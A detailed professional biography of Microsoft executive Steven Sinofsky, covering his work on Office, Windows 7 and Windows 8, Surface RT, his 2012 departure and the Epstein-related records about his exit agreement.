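# Steven Sinofsky: A Professional Biography, from Microsoft Office and Windows to AI Policy

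## From Cornell to the head of Microsoft Office

Steven Sinofsky (born 1965) is an American software executive and investor. He joined Microsoft in 1989, ran the development of Microsoft Office and then the Windows division, and left in 2012. He is now a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the AI debate, he is known mostly as a critic of AI regulation who argues from the history of the personal computer. He took part in much of that history, so his work at Microsoft is relevant to how far to trust his argument.

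### Education and first jobs

Sinofsky graduated from Cornell University in 1987 with a BA in chemistry and computer science. He then studied object-oriented languages and databases under J. Eliot B. Moss at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he completed a master's degree in 1989. Programs in object-oriented languages consist of objects, which bundle data with the operations allowed on it. Most databases of the time stored rows in tables, so programmers had to take objects apart to save them and rebuild them later. Moss was working on this problem in a project called Mneme, which combined features of programming languages and databases. Sinofsky also worked with Moss and two colleagues on getting Smalltalk-80, an early object-oriented language, to run on VAX minicomputers.

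Microsoft hired Sinofsky as a software design engineer in July 1989. He spent his first weeks in a training course with the programmer Doug Klunder. Sinofsky writes in his memoir *Hardcore Software* that Klunder had once quit the company because Bill Gates dropped a text-only spreadsheet in favour of graphical software. Sinofsky then worked on developer tools and was project lead on the first versions of the Microsoft Foundation Classes (MFC) and Visual C++.

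Around 1990, a Windows programmer had to write pages of repetitive code just to open a window, plus a loop that sent every mouse click and key press to the right place. MFC supplied this code in C++. Bennett and Williams, in *Chapter 2. MFC Class Library Overview*, call it an application framework because the library runs the program and calls the programmer's own code when needed. Visual C++ combined MFC with an editor, a compiler and tools that generated the starting code. Microsoft's *Class Libraries Users Guide* (1991) already included a tutorial for the library, and Visual C++ 1.0 followed in 1993. Microsoft stood to benefit because making Windows programs easier to write would lead to more of them.

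Sinofsky became technical assistant to Gates, who was chief executive at the time, only after this. Microsoft had hired him to write software, and his *Introducing "Hardcore Software"* lists the assistant's job among his later roles. The assistant had no product or schedule. The job was to follow new technology, help organise Gates's reading retreats (the "ThinkWeeks") and bring the right people together.

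### "Cornell is WIRED!"

In February 1994, snow stranded Sinofsky at Cornell for two days at the end of a recruiting trip. Microsoft's model for going online was then America Online (AOL), a dial-up service that offered over two million member households email, news and discussion inside its own closed system. Sinofsky recalls in *024. Discovering Cornell is Wired* that few people saw anything wrong with such a "walled garden". Microsoft was building a rival service under the code name Marvel.

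Sinofsky had worked for Cornell's computing department throughout his student years, and he used the delay to look up old colleagues. The phrase "Cornell is WIRED!" became associated with what he found. In his draft memo to Gates, *Computing at Cornell and the Internet* (1994), dated 13 February, he reported that the university had phased out its mainframe systems over a single autumn and moved its public Macintoshes to TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. More than 22,000 login IDs were in use. Email use had gone from under 1 percent of people to everyone "in practically no calendar time", and students crowded into computer rooms between classes to collect their messages on floppy disks. They could also check their grades and tuition balances on screen. Sinofsky used a low-end Macintosh to join a five-person video call across the country, in black and white at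 3 to 12 frames a second. Nearly all the software was free and came from universities. Cornell's computing staff did not know whether Windows could run TCP/IP.

The memo ends with eleven suggestions. Sinofsky wanted TCP/IP in both Chicago (the future Windows 95) and Windows NT, as easy to install as Apple's version, along with dial-up internet access. He wanted Microsoft to study the formats of the World Wide Web, "clearly an emerging standard", and to "really understand" why Marvel's content could not appear there. He suggested supporting someone else willing to write a browser for Windows, but did not propose that Microsoft write one itself. The commercial pitch was to take universities away from Apple, a narrower aim than the memo's later fame suggests.

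Sinofsky acknowledged that some of this work had already begun, and he referred readers to a fuller memo by J Allard, a young program manager in the networking group. Allard had sent the memo, *Windows: The Next Killer Application on the Internet* (Allard, 1994), to Microsoft's systems executives nineteen days earlier, with a copy to Sinofsky. He cited over two million connected machines, some 25 million users, and growth of more than 5 percent a month. He proposed that Microsoft "embrace, extend, then innovate" in three phases. It would ship Windows with basic internet connections in 1994, then build internet programs into it, then take the lead on new standards. Allard was blunter than Sinofsky about Marvel, which he wrote would "have a hard time competing with the growth of the Internet". Sinofsky added a description of ordinary people who already took the network for granted, and he worked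 close to Gates.

Sinofsky's *027. Internet Evangelist* describes a demonstration of the web, lasting about two hours, in which Gates kept matching each new thing to something Microsoft already had. Gates asked how the web differed from WinHelp, the Windows help system, which also showed formatted text with links. After some minutes, he and Sinofsky worked out that WinHelp could not link from one file to another, let alone to a file on someone else's computer. According to Sinofsky, the demonstrations changed Gates's mind quickly. Other teams asked whether the web would affect their schedules.

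About twenty senior people then met away from the office in April 1994, on the 5th according to the memoir, or the 6th according to notes Sinofsky circulated the following week. Gates called the internet a "mania" and told the group that Microsoft had already decided to make it part of the next wave of products and had only to work out how. In *028. Pivotal Offsite*, Sinofsky regards this meeting as the real turning point. It came a year before "The Internet Tidal Wave", the memo of 26 May 1995 in which Gates told the whole company that the internet came first.

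Outside accounts give Sinofsky less credit. In *Doing Windows, Part 11* (2022), part of a long history of the operating system, Gates asks the internet's advocates how anyone makes money from something free, and changes his mind only in May 1995. The best evidence for this reading comes from November 1994. On the day Microsoft agreed to pay Spyglass $2 million for browser code, Gates publicly announced Marvel, now named the Microsoft Network, as a proprietary service in the style of AOL. *Programming Windows*, another history, puts Sinofsky third among those who raised the alarm, behind Allard and Rob Glaser, a Microsoft executive who warned Gates in late 1993. It also says Sinofsky tried to persuade Gates that same year, to little effect, which is hard to reconcile with the memoir's account of the snowstorm converting Sinofsky. As late as May 1995, Gates was "not delighted" to read a forecast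 that the web would come to rival and even surpass Windows, according to its author, Ben Slivka, the engineer in charge of the browser, in *The Web is the Next Platform, 5/27/1995* (2017).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The notes from April 1994 show Gates committed to supporting the internet, and the Tidal Wave memo credits people who had pressed for it "over the last year". But adding the internet to Windows was a much smaller step than accepting that the internet might make the Microsoft Network pointless, and the sceptics have the better case on the second point. The popular story that the Cornell memo led to the Tidal Wave memo gives the Cornell memo too much credit. Sinofsky himself writes in *029. Telling the Untold Story* that "all I contributed was email and meetings".

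### One suite, one date

Later in 1994 Sinofsky joined the newly formed Office Product Unit as group program manager. Program managers at Microsoft write feature specifications and keep developers and testers working to the same plan. A group program manager is senior and leads the program managers, but does not run the product.

Office was then mostly a set of separate programs sold in one box. Different teams built Word, Excel and PowerPoint on their own schedules, and Office 4.0 shipped with older versions of some programs because the new ones were not finished. The new unit had to produce a suite with consistent design and engineering. That meant writing common parts, such as toolbars and drawing tools, once and using the same code in every program. All the programs also had to be ready on the same day, so teams that had once set their own release dates now had to wait for the slowest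 one.

| Release | Shipped | Sinofsky's position |
|---|---|---|
| Office 95 | August 1995 | Program management |
| Office 97 | November 1996 | Program management |
| Office 2000 | June 1999 | Vice president, from December 1998 |
| Office XP | May 2001 | Senior vice president, from 2000 |
| Office 2003 | October 2003 | Senior vice president |
| Office 2007 | November 2006 | Led development until the move to Windows earlier that year |

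A speaker biography from the conference organiser SaaStr credits Sinofsky with overseeing six major releases. The total reaches six only if it includes Office 95, when he was not yet in charge, and Office 2007, which shipped after he had left the role.

The planning method that Sinofsky later took to Windows developed in the Office group. A release began with a written plan, settled before the main coding started, that set out its themes and intended customers. Coding was divided into milestones, and at the end of each one the team fixed bugs before adding more features. When a feature ran late, the team preferred to cut it rather than delay the release. From Office 97 onward, releases came between two and just over three years apart, a steady pace for software of that size.

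### The customer becomes a company

Sinofsky planned Office 2000 mainly for corporate IT departments. In *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky (2022) says he put individual buyers second from the start because a product that tries to serve two groups with opposing wishes ends up a mess. Individuals did not want the administrators' features, while administrators wanted fewer features and turned off those they thought might waste time or lead to support calls. Corporate reviewers liked the result, but Walt Mossberg of the *Wall Street Journal*, the leading consumer reviewer of the day, wrote in his headline that it was not for the little guy. Sinofsky writes that the review hurt but that the decision was right.

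Office revenue had shifted toward Enterprise Agreements, under which a large company paid for Office on every PC for a fixed term, usually three years, and received any new version released in that time. Microsoft counted the income gradually over the contract and reported the remainder as "unearned revenue". Sinofsky remembers that figure growing "at a crazy rate", but by the numbers he quotes, it rose less than 2 percent for Office and developer tools together, from $1.96 billion in June 1999 to $1.99 billion a year later. The Windows figure rose by about 20 percent.

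He is more persuasive on the drawbacks. Contracts started in different years, so at any moment roughly a third of customers used the current release, a third the one before and a third the one before that. Every new version therefore had to upgrade cleanly from software six or seven years old. Release dates also became a "game" that Sinofsky writes he "hated." A customer who signed at the right moment could get an extra version, and if Microsoft then shipped a month late, that customer wanted compensation. The sales force therefore pressed for a public date, but the product teams could never give one because an announcement would have upset the accounting and let buyers time their contracts.

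The loss of feedback from sales may have mattered more. When people bought Office one box at a time, the team learned that a release was dull because it sold badly. Under the contracts, customers had paid before the product existed, so revenue looked healthy whether or not anyone installed it. Sinofsky thinks this clouded Microsoft's judgement of its own products over time. He also calls the Enterprise Agreement one of the most brilliant decisions in the company's history, because it taught Microsoft to sell subscriptions long before it had an online service to sell.

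The unease about complexity in Sinofsky's memoir dates back to at least 1998. In a memo that March, which the anti-Microsoft site Techrights has published in *Microsoft and the looming software quality crisis*, he warned colleagues that the industry was heading for a crisis of public confidence in software quality, and pointed to the growing complexity of products and the number of people working on each.

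### Clippy and the ribbon

For users, complexity meant a program with far more commands than anyone could find. The Office team tried two very different remedies in Sinofsky's time.

Clippy, an animated paperclip, was the default character of the Office Assistant, which was introduced in Office 97. The software inferred from a user's actions what they were trying to do and offered help, most famously when someone began typing a letter. Microsoft researchers had worked on statistical models to estimate a user's goal and whether offering help was worth the interruption. The version that shipped used much simpler rules and kept offering help that users had already declined. Many users loathed it. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, mocked Clippy in its advertising for that release, and removed the feature from Office 2007.

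The ribbon took the opposite approach and relied very little on guesswork. It replaced most of the menus and toolbars in Word, Excel and PowerPoint with a single band across the top of the window, divided into tabs by task, so that commands that had been three levels down were easy to see. Julie Larson-Green led the design in Sinofsky's organisation, and Microsoft showed it publicly in September 2005. Sinofsky was the executive who backed the ribbon through planning and most of development, but he moved to Windows in 2006, before Office 2007 reached customers, and others finished and launched it.

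Most reviewers thought the new layout was better but warned that it would take time to learn. Experienced users were angrier, because their old habits no longer worked and Microsoft provided no way to restore the old menus. Small software firms were soon selling add-ons that did. The ribbon also meant retraining staff, a problem Sinofsky had described and a main reason corporate buyers skipped upgrades. Microsoft kept it anyway and extended it to the rest of the suite in Office 2010.

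## Windows 7, Windows 8 and the dispute over what went wrong

Sinofsky moved to Windows in 2006, as Microsoft was finishing Windows Vista after what Directions on Microsoft (2012), a research firm that follows the company, calls a difficult five-year development cycle. Vista soon had a terrible reputation. According to *Programming Windows*, it came out without the most interesting features Microsoft had promised, ran slowly on existing PCs, and had trouble with a lot of software and hardware. Microsoft had to keep selling the previous version, Windows XP, for small, cheap laptops.

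### Fixing Vista

Sinofsky shared the job of repairing Windows with Jon DeVaan. For a joint speech, Microsoft (2008) listed DeVaan as head of the "Core Operating System Division" and Sinofsky as head of "Windows and Windows Live", which covered what users saw and online services such as Hotmail. They reorganised the team before planning began. Sinofsky recounts in *088. Planning the Most Important Windows Ever* that planning ran from December 2006 to July 2007 and that the team set the plan and schedule in advance, as the Office group had done. Late changes needed a code review and discussion among many people. In *096. Ultraseven (Launching Windows 7)*, he writes that a beta, or public test version, did not have to be perfect as long as the team knew what was still wrong with it.

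Microsoft used to describe each new version of Windows long before it was ready. This gave outside programmers time to write software for the new system, but with Vista, Microsoft announced features that it never delivered. Sinofsky would not promise or even discuss a feature until the team was sure of it. He also stopped calling releases "major" or "minor".

Once the team started talking publicly, it wrote at length about matters such as how long a PC takes to start. *The Engineering Windows 7 Blog* (Sinofsky, 2022) collects these posts, which ran from August 2008 to February 2010. Sinofsky also wrote more than 1,000 pages of internal posts for a team of about 4,000, so that everyone could read the goals and the reasons for them.

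*One Strategy* (2009), by Sinofsky and Harvard Business School professor Marco Iansiti, centers on a selection of the internal posts, with academic commentary by Iansiti. The book is a useful record of the method because Sinofsky wrote the posts before the outcome was known. But he and Iansiti chose which posts to print, and they published the book in November 2009, a few weeks after Windows 7 went on sale and before Sinofsky had tried the method on a riskier product.

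Windows 7 suited it well. Steve Ballmer, who had succeeded Gates as chief executive, announced the beta on 8 January 2009, and people reached the limit of 2.5 million downloads before his speech ended. The team signed off the final version on 13 July, and Windows 7 went on sale on 22 October. David Pogue of the *New York Times* summed up the beta as "Vista, fixed". Walt Mossberg, who had been hard on Office 2000, thought it much better than Vista. Some of the improvement came from the passage of time. Pogue pointed out that Windows 7 needed the same hardware as Vista had three years earlier, so fewer people would have to buy a new PC to run it.

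### 450 million copies

Microsoft sold over 100 million Windows 7 licences in the first six months, according to its *Windows 7 still going strong* (2010), and more than 240 million in the first year, according to its *Celebrating Windows 7 at 1 Year* (2010). Accounts of Sinofsky's career often quote a later figure, 450 million by September 2011, sometimes as copies and sometimes as users. Sinofsky was counting copies when he told developers on 13 September that "we are approaching over 450 million copies of Windows 7 sold", according to the transcript Microsoft (2011) published. The only count of people in that part of the speech is 542 million, for the Windows Live services.

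Licence sales don't show how many people used Windows 7, because PC makers and companies buy licences in bulk, some copies sit on unsold machines, and several people may share one PC. Microsoft itself blurred this distinction in January 2012, when *Windows at CES 2012* (2012) went from a run of licence figures straight to "more than half a billion PCs" running Windows 7. By the launch of Windows 8, the total was over 670 million licences, according to Microsoft's *Windows 8 Launch in NYC* (2012).

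### Four bets against the iPad

Apple announced the iPad in January 2010. On 24 March, Sinofsky's team presented its plan for Windows 8 to 6,000 employees in Seattle. Analysts were forecasting that PC sales would rise from 317 million a year to almost 500 million by the time Windows 8 shipped. Sinofsky recalls in *100. A Daring and Bold Vision* that this "never happened". He feared that customers would be content with Windows 7 and spend their money on something other than a new PC.

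The most visible bet was the Start screen, a full screen of coloured tiles that Windows 8 opened on instead of the desktop with its Start menu. A tile launched a program and could show live information from it, such as the latest email. Sinofsky wanted one place to launch programs, switch between them and see notifications. The iPad needed only a finger, whereas Windows 7 accepted touch but had menus and buttons sized for a mouse pointer. Steve Jobs told a conference in June 2010 that the older Tablet PCs had failed partly for this reason. Sinofsky, who was in the front row, thought he was right.

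Microsoft also bet on one system, Windows 8, for both tablets and PCs. Apple had built the iPhone's software from the Mac's, as Sinofsky describes in *092. Platform Disruption…While Building Windows 7*, but it sold the two as separate systems and kept the Mac going. In Windows 8, new apps filled the screen and came from a Microsoft store, while older programs still ran on a desktop behind the tiles. The store was Microsoft's answer to Apple's App Store. Sinofsky had seen the need for one in 2010, when he stood in the rain after a San Francisco wedding while other guests summoned cars with UberCab, an app his Microsoft phone did not have. If every new PC could run the new apps, developers would have a huge market to write for.

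The plan left out phones. The Windows Phone team was working from older code on a different schedule, and Sinofsky judged that his own team could not responsibly take on a phone as well. That was probably sensible engineering, but it made the platform less attractive to developers, who were writing their best new apps for the iPhone first.

The third bet was on ARM chips. Ordinary PCs used Intel's x86 design, while phones and the iPad used chips that drew much less power, based on designs from the British company ARM. Sinofsky put the iPad's battery life at nine hours of video. Microsoft's ARM tablet would last more than nine hours, compared with four or five for the Intel version. Because Intel was Microsoft's closest partner, Ballmer had to telephone its chief executive, Paul Otellini, with the news. According to Sinofsky's *101. Reimagining Windows from the Chipset to the Experience*,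 he began, "Paul, you're not going to view this favorably."

A program built for an Intel chip will not run on an ARM chip unless its makers rebuild it or the system translates it as it runs. Sinofsky wanted neither, because he thought the old programs were insecure and wasted power, and he meant ARM to be a clean break. The ARM version of Windows 8 therefore ran only new apps, except for Office, its most important software. The Office group was willing to experiment with OneNote, its note-taking program, but Sinofsky's *105. New Ultrabooks, Old Office, and the Big Consumer Preview* describes his frustration at getting little more from the group. So Microsoft shipped the existing Office on the ARM version, which meant keeping the old desktop and needing a trackpad.

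Finally, Microsoft built its own computers. This was a risk because most Windows profit came through about half a dozen PC makers, who would not want to compete with their supplier. In *107. Click In With Surface*, Sinofsky argues that these companies would never produce a rival to the iPad. They were fighting each other for market share with cheap plastic cases, while Apple was using thousands of milling machines to make aluminium ones. A secret team started in June 2010 and used more than 200 code names. Microsoft (2012) announced two Surface tablets on 18 June 2012, the ARM-based Surface RT and the Intel-based Surface Pro. Their kickstand and thin keyboard cover were meant to make them better than an iPad for office work.

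Ballmer preferred low prices and high volume, while Sinofsky wanted to start with expensive products and work down, as Tesla was doing with cars. The tablet's case used a magnesium alloy whose high upfront cost made sense only if Microsoft produced a great many tablets. The board, which Sinofsky thinks was still upset about a $1.15 billion charge for faulty Xbox consoles in 2007, questioned the spending. He told the directors he was certain they should go ahead.

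### Too soon, or badly designed?

Windows 8 went on sale on 26 October 2012. Sinofsky (2022), in *108. The End of the PC Revolution [Epilogue]*, starts with the sentence "Windows 8 was a failure." He blames mostly timing and impatience. In his account, the people who loved PCs wanted "more Windows 7", and Microsoft gave up after one version, although its products had nearly always needed three to get right. In an interview with Ars Technica in October 2022, he called Windows 8 "too much and too soon".

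Critics blamed the design and the people who would not change it. A month before Windows 8 went on sale, Fortune (2012) compared it to New Coke. Shutting down took three or four steps, and the desktop had lost the Start button people used to reach everything else. Sinofsky replied that people had "again and again adapted to new paradigms" throughout the history of computing. *Programming Windows* criticizes the team's conduct more harshly, saying it published one wordy blog post after another defending the design and ignored complaints from inside and outside the company.

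Some early reviewers liked Windows 8, so not everyone saw the failure coming. Pogue wrote of the test version in February 2012 that Microsoft had "created something new and delightful". A reviewer for MIT Technology Review who had used the new design on a phone, a Surface tablet and a PC thought the critics were wrong. Many of the complaints came from people using a desktop with a mouse, who had the least to gain from a system designed for touch. Their complaints are a stronger argument against giving everyone the same Start screen than against the screen itself.

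Sinofsky's memoir gives some support to the charge of a closed way of working. He writes that the problems were "readily apparent" to him the moment Windows 8 shipped, and that nothing reviewers wrote surprised him. If so, the team released a product with faults it knew about and counted on fixing them later. The rule of saying nothing until a feature was ready also left little time to reconsider decisions. Developers first got a test version in September 2011, less than seven months before the planned finishing date of 4 April 2012, though the team didn't finish until August. A late unveiling did little harm to Windows 7, which refined a familiar product, but Windows 8 was a new way of using a PC, and the team had already made most of the decisions by the time outsiders saw it.

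The team backed its blog posts with usage data from millions of PCs. Such data only records how people use the system they have, so it could show that people opened the Start menu less often than before, but not how lost they would feel without it.

Sales of Windows 8 are little help in deciding between the two readings. Microsoft announced 40 million licences after a month and 60 million by 8 January 2013. By May the total had passed 100 million, about as many as Windows 7 sold in its first six months. Most people get Windows with a new PC, so licence figures for both versions are a better measure of PC sales than of approval. Despite these sales, Tami Reller, head of marketing and finance for Windows, told the *Financial Times* in May that "the learning curve is definitely real" and that the company would change key aspects of the software, according to a summary in Slashdot's *Microsoft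 Prepares Rethink On Windows 8*.

### The Surface RT warning

There is much less dispute about Surface RT, because it sold so badly. Within weeks of its release, in November 2012, Sinofsky warned Ballmer by email that "Surface is about to catastrophically fail in a very public way". The tablet was selling at a tenth of Microsoft's lowest forecast. The emails came out years later with the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Windows Central's *Former Windows chief shared confidential Microsoft emails with Epstein* quotes the exchange at length.

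Microsoft was selling Surface RT only through its own shops and website. Sinofsky wanted to put people on planes the following Monday to sign up other retailers. The alternative was to stop production, at a cost he called "off the scale". Ballmer worried about how PC makers would react and did not want to rush. Kevin Turner, the chief operating officer, thought a move during the holiday season would leave PC makers "incensed". He also saw no need for alarm, and proposed telling the public that Microsoft had limited sales on purpose and that the tablet had exceeded expectations.

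On 18 July 2013, Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY13 Q4* reported a $900 million charge for "Surface RT inventory adjustments". eWeek reported that Amy Hood, the finance chief, explained on the earnings call that Microsoft had cut the tablet's price by $150 to $349 and marked down parts and accessories.

The emails show that Sinofsky saw the inventory problem early and said so plainly, which is to his credit, but not that he had been right about the product. His remedy was more shops, and he wrote that even opening them at once would only give Microsoft "a shot" at selling what it was making. Choices he had defended also contributed to the size of the stockpile, since the expensive case needed a long production run to pay for itself.

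### What Microsoft took back and what lasted

Windows 8.1 restored the Start button in 2013, but pressing it only opened the tiled Start screen. Windows 10 brought back a proper Start menu in 2015 and let the new apps run in ordinary windows on the desktop. Microsoft also stopped developing the ARM version that could not run old programs. These reversals support the critics' case against the Start screen, because Microsoft changed the parts they had complained about most.

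They also bear on Sinofsky's argument about three versions. The first releases of Windows and Word had few users, so Microsoft could improve them without upsetting many people. Windows 8 replaced a product with hundreds of millions of users, although Sinofsky himself calls its new half a "1.0 release", perhaps even 0.9. Microsoft also kept making Surface computers and turned them into an established line, contrary to his suggestion that it erased everything.

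Other ideas in Windows 8 did well later. Ars Technica notes that Apple adopted side-by-side apps and swiping from the edge of the screen on the iPad. Windows laptops with ARM chips returned in large numbers in 2024. Stratechery's *Windows Returns* calls the first Surface, which also used an ARM chip, "painfully slow" and says the almost complete lack of third-party software for ARM made this worse. Microsoft later made ARM attractive by adding a layer that translates Intel programs, giving up the clean break that Sinofsky had insisted on.

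### The MacBook Neo

Sinofsky reopened the question on 11 March 2026, after buying a MacBook Neo, a cheap Apple laptop with a phone chip. He had long told himself that being early was much the same as being wrong, but using the Neo made him doubt it. In *239. Mac Neo and my afternoon of reflection and melancholy*, Sinofsky (2026) concludes, "We were early, but not wrong."

Sinofsky argues that the hardware was ready in 2012. Surface RT had 2 gigabytes of memory and cost $599 with a keyboard. By his account it had no trouble with Office or the web, which is hard to reconcile with Stratechery's description. He now thinks Microsoft went wrong by failing to move developers to the new kind of app fast enough. He is "certain" that with a few more years of effort Windows would have reached the point where the Neo is today, though he admits this is "complete fantasy" in dozens of ways. He writes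 that the Start screen "might have been wrong but it wasn't early" and was easy to fix, which concedes a good part of what critics had been saying since 2012.

Jason Snell, writing at Six Colors (2026), a site about Apple, agreed with the part about old software. He wrote that Microsoft knew where Windows had to go, but the compatibility that made Windows so hard to leave also made real change almost impossible. Apple had been willing to break old programs and annoy people.

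Apple did it in stages, though. By Sinofsky's account, it spent two decades moving developers to newer tools and used translation software to keep existing programs running when it changed chips. He moved everything from his old MacBook to the Neo, including Office, Chrome and Zoom, and could not tell the difference. Surface RT owners in 2012 could not bring over any of their old Windows programs. Sinofsky had ruled out a gradual approach because any halfway step at Microsoft "was in practice a lifetime commitment", and the later history of Windows on ARM suggests he had a point. The Neo's success supports the idea of cheap laptops with phone chips. But Apple never asked customers to give up their old software all at once, so the Neo is little evidence that they would have accepted it.

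## Leaving Microsoft, and work since as teacher, investor and memoirist

Microsoft announced on 12 November 2012, seventeen days after Windows 8 went on sale, that Sinofsky was leaving. He stopped running the Windows division that day, and his employment ended on 31 December. His job was split between two people, who both reported directly to Ballmer. Julie Larson-Green, who had led the design of the Office ribbon and then run program management for Windows 7 and Windows 8, took over engineering for Windows and Microsoft's hardware. Tami Reller, the division's head of finance and marketing, took charge of the business side.

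Many people had expected him to get Ballmer's job. The news shocked people inside and outside the company, according to Lev-Ram (2012) in *Microsoft is entering a new era*.

### The exit agreement

Microsoft paid its executives partly in stock that became theirs, or vested, in stages. An executive who resigned would normally lose any unvested stock, but Sinofsky kept most of his. Under the agreement in Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2013), filed with the US securities regulator on 3 July 2013, he was to receive the value of all his unvested awards from before the 2013 fiscal year and half of his award for that year, which came to 418,361 shares. Microsoft would pay in instalments until August 2016, at the market price on each date. The press reported a figure of about $14 million, based on that week's share price. The price rose over the next three years, so he probably received more.

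In return, Sinofsky agreed not to work for certain competitors or encourage certain customers to choose their products. He also agreed not to recruit Microsoft's staff or disparage the company, to keep its information confidential, and to give up any legal claims against it. GeekWire reported that the non-compete and non-disparagement terms lasted only until the end of 2013. The filing did not name the competitors, but CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2013) listed Amazon, Apple, EMC, Facebook, Google, Oracle and VMware.

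Microsoft called this a "Retirement Agreement", though the same filing refers to his resignation. In a statement that The Next Web (2013) printed, the company compared the payments to the benefits it gives employees who retire at 55 or older with at least 15 years' service. Sinofsky had 23 years' service but was still in his forties, so Microsoft was treating him as a retiree although he was too young to qualify. In return, he promised to help with intellectual property lawsuits until January 2017 and could not take what he knew straight to Apple or Google. Companies make deals like this both with people they want to lose and with people they would rather keep, so the terms don't show who wanted the separation.

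### Whose decision was it?

The official position was that Sinofsky and Microsoft had reached a mutual decision, according to PhoneArena's *Windows head Steven Sinofsky is leaving Microsoft immediately*. But the announcement by Microsoft (2012) does not use the word "mutual" and gives no reason for his departure. In an email to employees that evening, Sinofsky presented the choice as his own. He wrote that he had always advocated using the break between product cycles to reflect and look ahead, and that he had decided to leave after more than 23 years, according to the text in Tom's Hardware's *These Were Sinofsky's Final Words to Microsoft Employees*. He also insisted that he was not leaving because of a dispute inside the company, Engadget's *Steven Sinofsky leaves Microsoft* (2012) reported that day.

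Press reports, many based on unnamed people at Microsoft, described friction between Sinofsky and other senior executives, including Ballmer. In these accounts, he ran his own division superbly but was hard for the others to work with. A month later, GeekWire wrote about "Ballmer, Sinofsky and the struggle for the soul of Microsoft". Lev-Ram left open whether someone had asked Sinofsky to leave.

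Ballmer's statements give the reports some support. He thanked Sinofsky and said it was "imperative that we continue to drive alignment across all Microsoft teams". He praised Larson-Green partly for "a proven ability to work across product groups". Executives choose such phrases carefully, and these were probably a comment on her predecessor. Ballmer also acted to bring teams together. In early July 2013, The Register (2013) expected Microsoft to merge the Windows group with the Windows Phone team, which Sinofsky had left out of his plans for Windows 8. Later that month Ballmer put both under one head of engineering, Terry Myerson, who came from the phone side.

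The November emails about Surface RT are better evidence, because the people involved wrote them at the time and did not expect outsiders to read them. In them, Sinofsky disagreed with both Ballmer and Turner about how urgently to act. The disagreement was serious, but a single argument about distribution does not show that Ballmer forced him out.

The emails are also hard to reconcile with Sinofsky's account of a planned pause between products. He must have written them in his last days in charge, when he was still pressing for immediate action. He later said that Windows 8 needed two more versions to get right, yet he left after the first. Paul Thurrott, a longtime Windows journalist, writes in his review of the memoir, *Hardcore Software by Steven Sinofsky*, that the exit left the team "confused and directionless", and that Sinofsky apologises for this in the book.

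Thurrott adds that in the memoir Sinofsky accepts that the split was mutual, which goes further than the 2012 email. The public record may not support a more exact account. There is good evidence of friction but none that Ballmer dismissed him, and even if the split was mutual, either man could have raised the subject first.

### What the Epstein files added

Records released by the US Justice Department in 2026 show that Jeffrey Epstein became the lead negotiator of Sinofsky's exit terms, according to the Fortune investigation *How Jeffrey Epstein pulled Bill Gates and Microsoft into a web* (Roytburg and Edwards, 2026). Epstein was already a registered sex offender when Sinofsky left Microsoft, having pleaded guilty in 2008 to prostitution offences involving a minor. The department released the records on 30 January under a law meant to reveal what the government knew about Epstein's sexual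 abuse of girls, and said the total would exceed 3 million pages (Sisak and Richer, 2026).

The two men had been discussing the departure for months when Epstein wrote on 3 April 2013, "I will charge you a one million dollar fee". Three days later, he sent Sinofsky a copy of the agreement and asked for comments. When they discussed the non-disparagement clause, Epstein warned that once Microsoft disclosed it, it "appears they are buying your silence", and Sinofsky agreed. Roytburg and Edwards think Epstein wanted to create that impression, but he also called the language "very weak", which sounds more like a complaint about the draft. Sinofsky's lawyers copied Epstein on their emails about the terms. On 17 September, Epstein's accountant confirmed that $1,000,000 had arrived, about 7 percent of the value of the stock.

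Sinofsky also forwarded the Surface RT emails to Epstein. His covering note, which Windows Central quotes, begins "MS wrote off 900M on inventory". Microsoft announced the write-off in July 2013, so he seems to have sent the emails after he had left the company and renewed his promise of confidentiality. Windows Central could not establish why he shared them.

The files add only hearsay about why Sinofsky left. In July 2011, someone who knew both men told Epstein that Gates thought Sinofsky "too mean to be a CEO". If that is accurate, Sinofsky's chances of succeeding Ballmer were weaker than the press believed, although Gates was no longer running the company.

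Epstein also got involved in Sinofsky's job search, which included Apple and Samsung. In late November 2012, he told Sinofsky that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, was "excited to meet". By Epstein's account, Cook then declined because he had heard that Sinofsky was starting a company with someone whose name Epstein could not spell. AppleInsider takes this to be Scott Forstall, who had just lost his job running the iPhone's software. Epstein had an interest in seeming well connected, so his account of Cook's thinking is weak evidence. Sinofsky's own report is more useful. In May 2013, he told Epstein that he had spoken to Cook, who asked him to get in touch when he wanted to work full time. Sinofsky had explained that his non-compete ran to the end of the year. He also kept Epstein informed about the opportunity at Andreessen Horowitz, according to *a16z exec Steven Sinofsky had murky dealings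 with Jeffrey Epstein* (Lazarus, 2026).

Lazarus reported in March 2026 that Sinofsky had not been charged with or accused of any wrongdoing. Sinofsky and Microsoft both declined to comment to Fortune. The payment came up again that month, when Epstein's accountant, Richard Kahn, testified to the House Oversight Committee behind closed doors. Committee chair James Comer said afterwards that Kahn had confirmed five paying clients, and Michigan Public (2026) lists Sinofsky among them. According to the Associated Press report published by PBS, *Epstein's longtime accountant testifies on his wealth and business ties*, none of the five had been accused of wrongdoing over their dealings with Epstein.

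### Harvard and Andreessen Horowitz

Sinofsky's first work after Microsoft was teaching. He had been a visiting scholar at Harvard Business School in 1998, while working in the Office group, and he returned in 2013. Press reports from that year call him an "executive in residence", a title business schools give to experienced managers who teach without joining the permanent faculty. He also started a blog called Learning by Shipping ("shipping" means releasing a product). ZDNet's *Sinofsky speaks! Former Microsoft exec to publish memoirs online* later noted that he wrote at length on the blog about technology and management but avoided stories about Microsoft.

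He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, in August 2013. Some biographies give 2012, perhaps because he first met its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, late that year. He was still under the non-compete when he joined, but the companies CRN listed did not include a venture capital firm.

Venture capital firms use other people's money to buy stakes in young companies. They often receive a seat on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions. A firm's full-time partners usually fill these seats, but each has time for only a limited number of companies. As a board partner, Sinofsky represents the firm on the boards of some of its companies without being a full-time partner. He wrote in 2013 that he would do this "when the opportunities present themselves", and that he remained free to pursue other business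 and product work. CRN took this to mean that he did not intend to make venture capital his new career. He planned to start with software for office work, the field he knew best.

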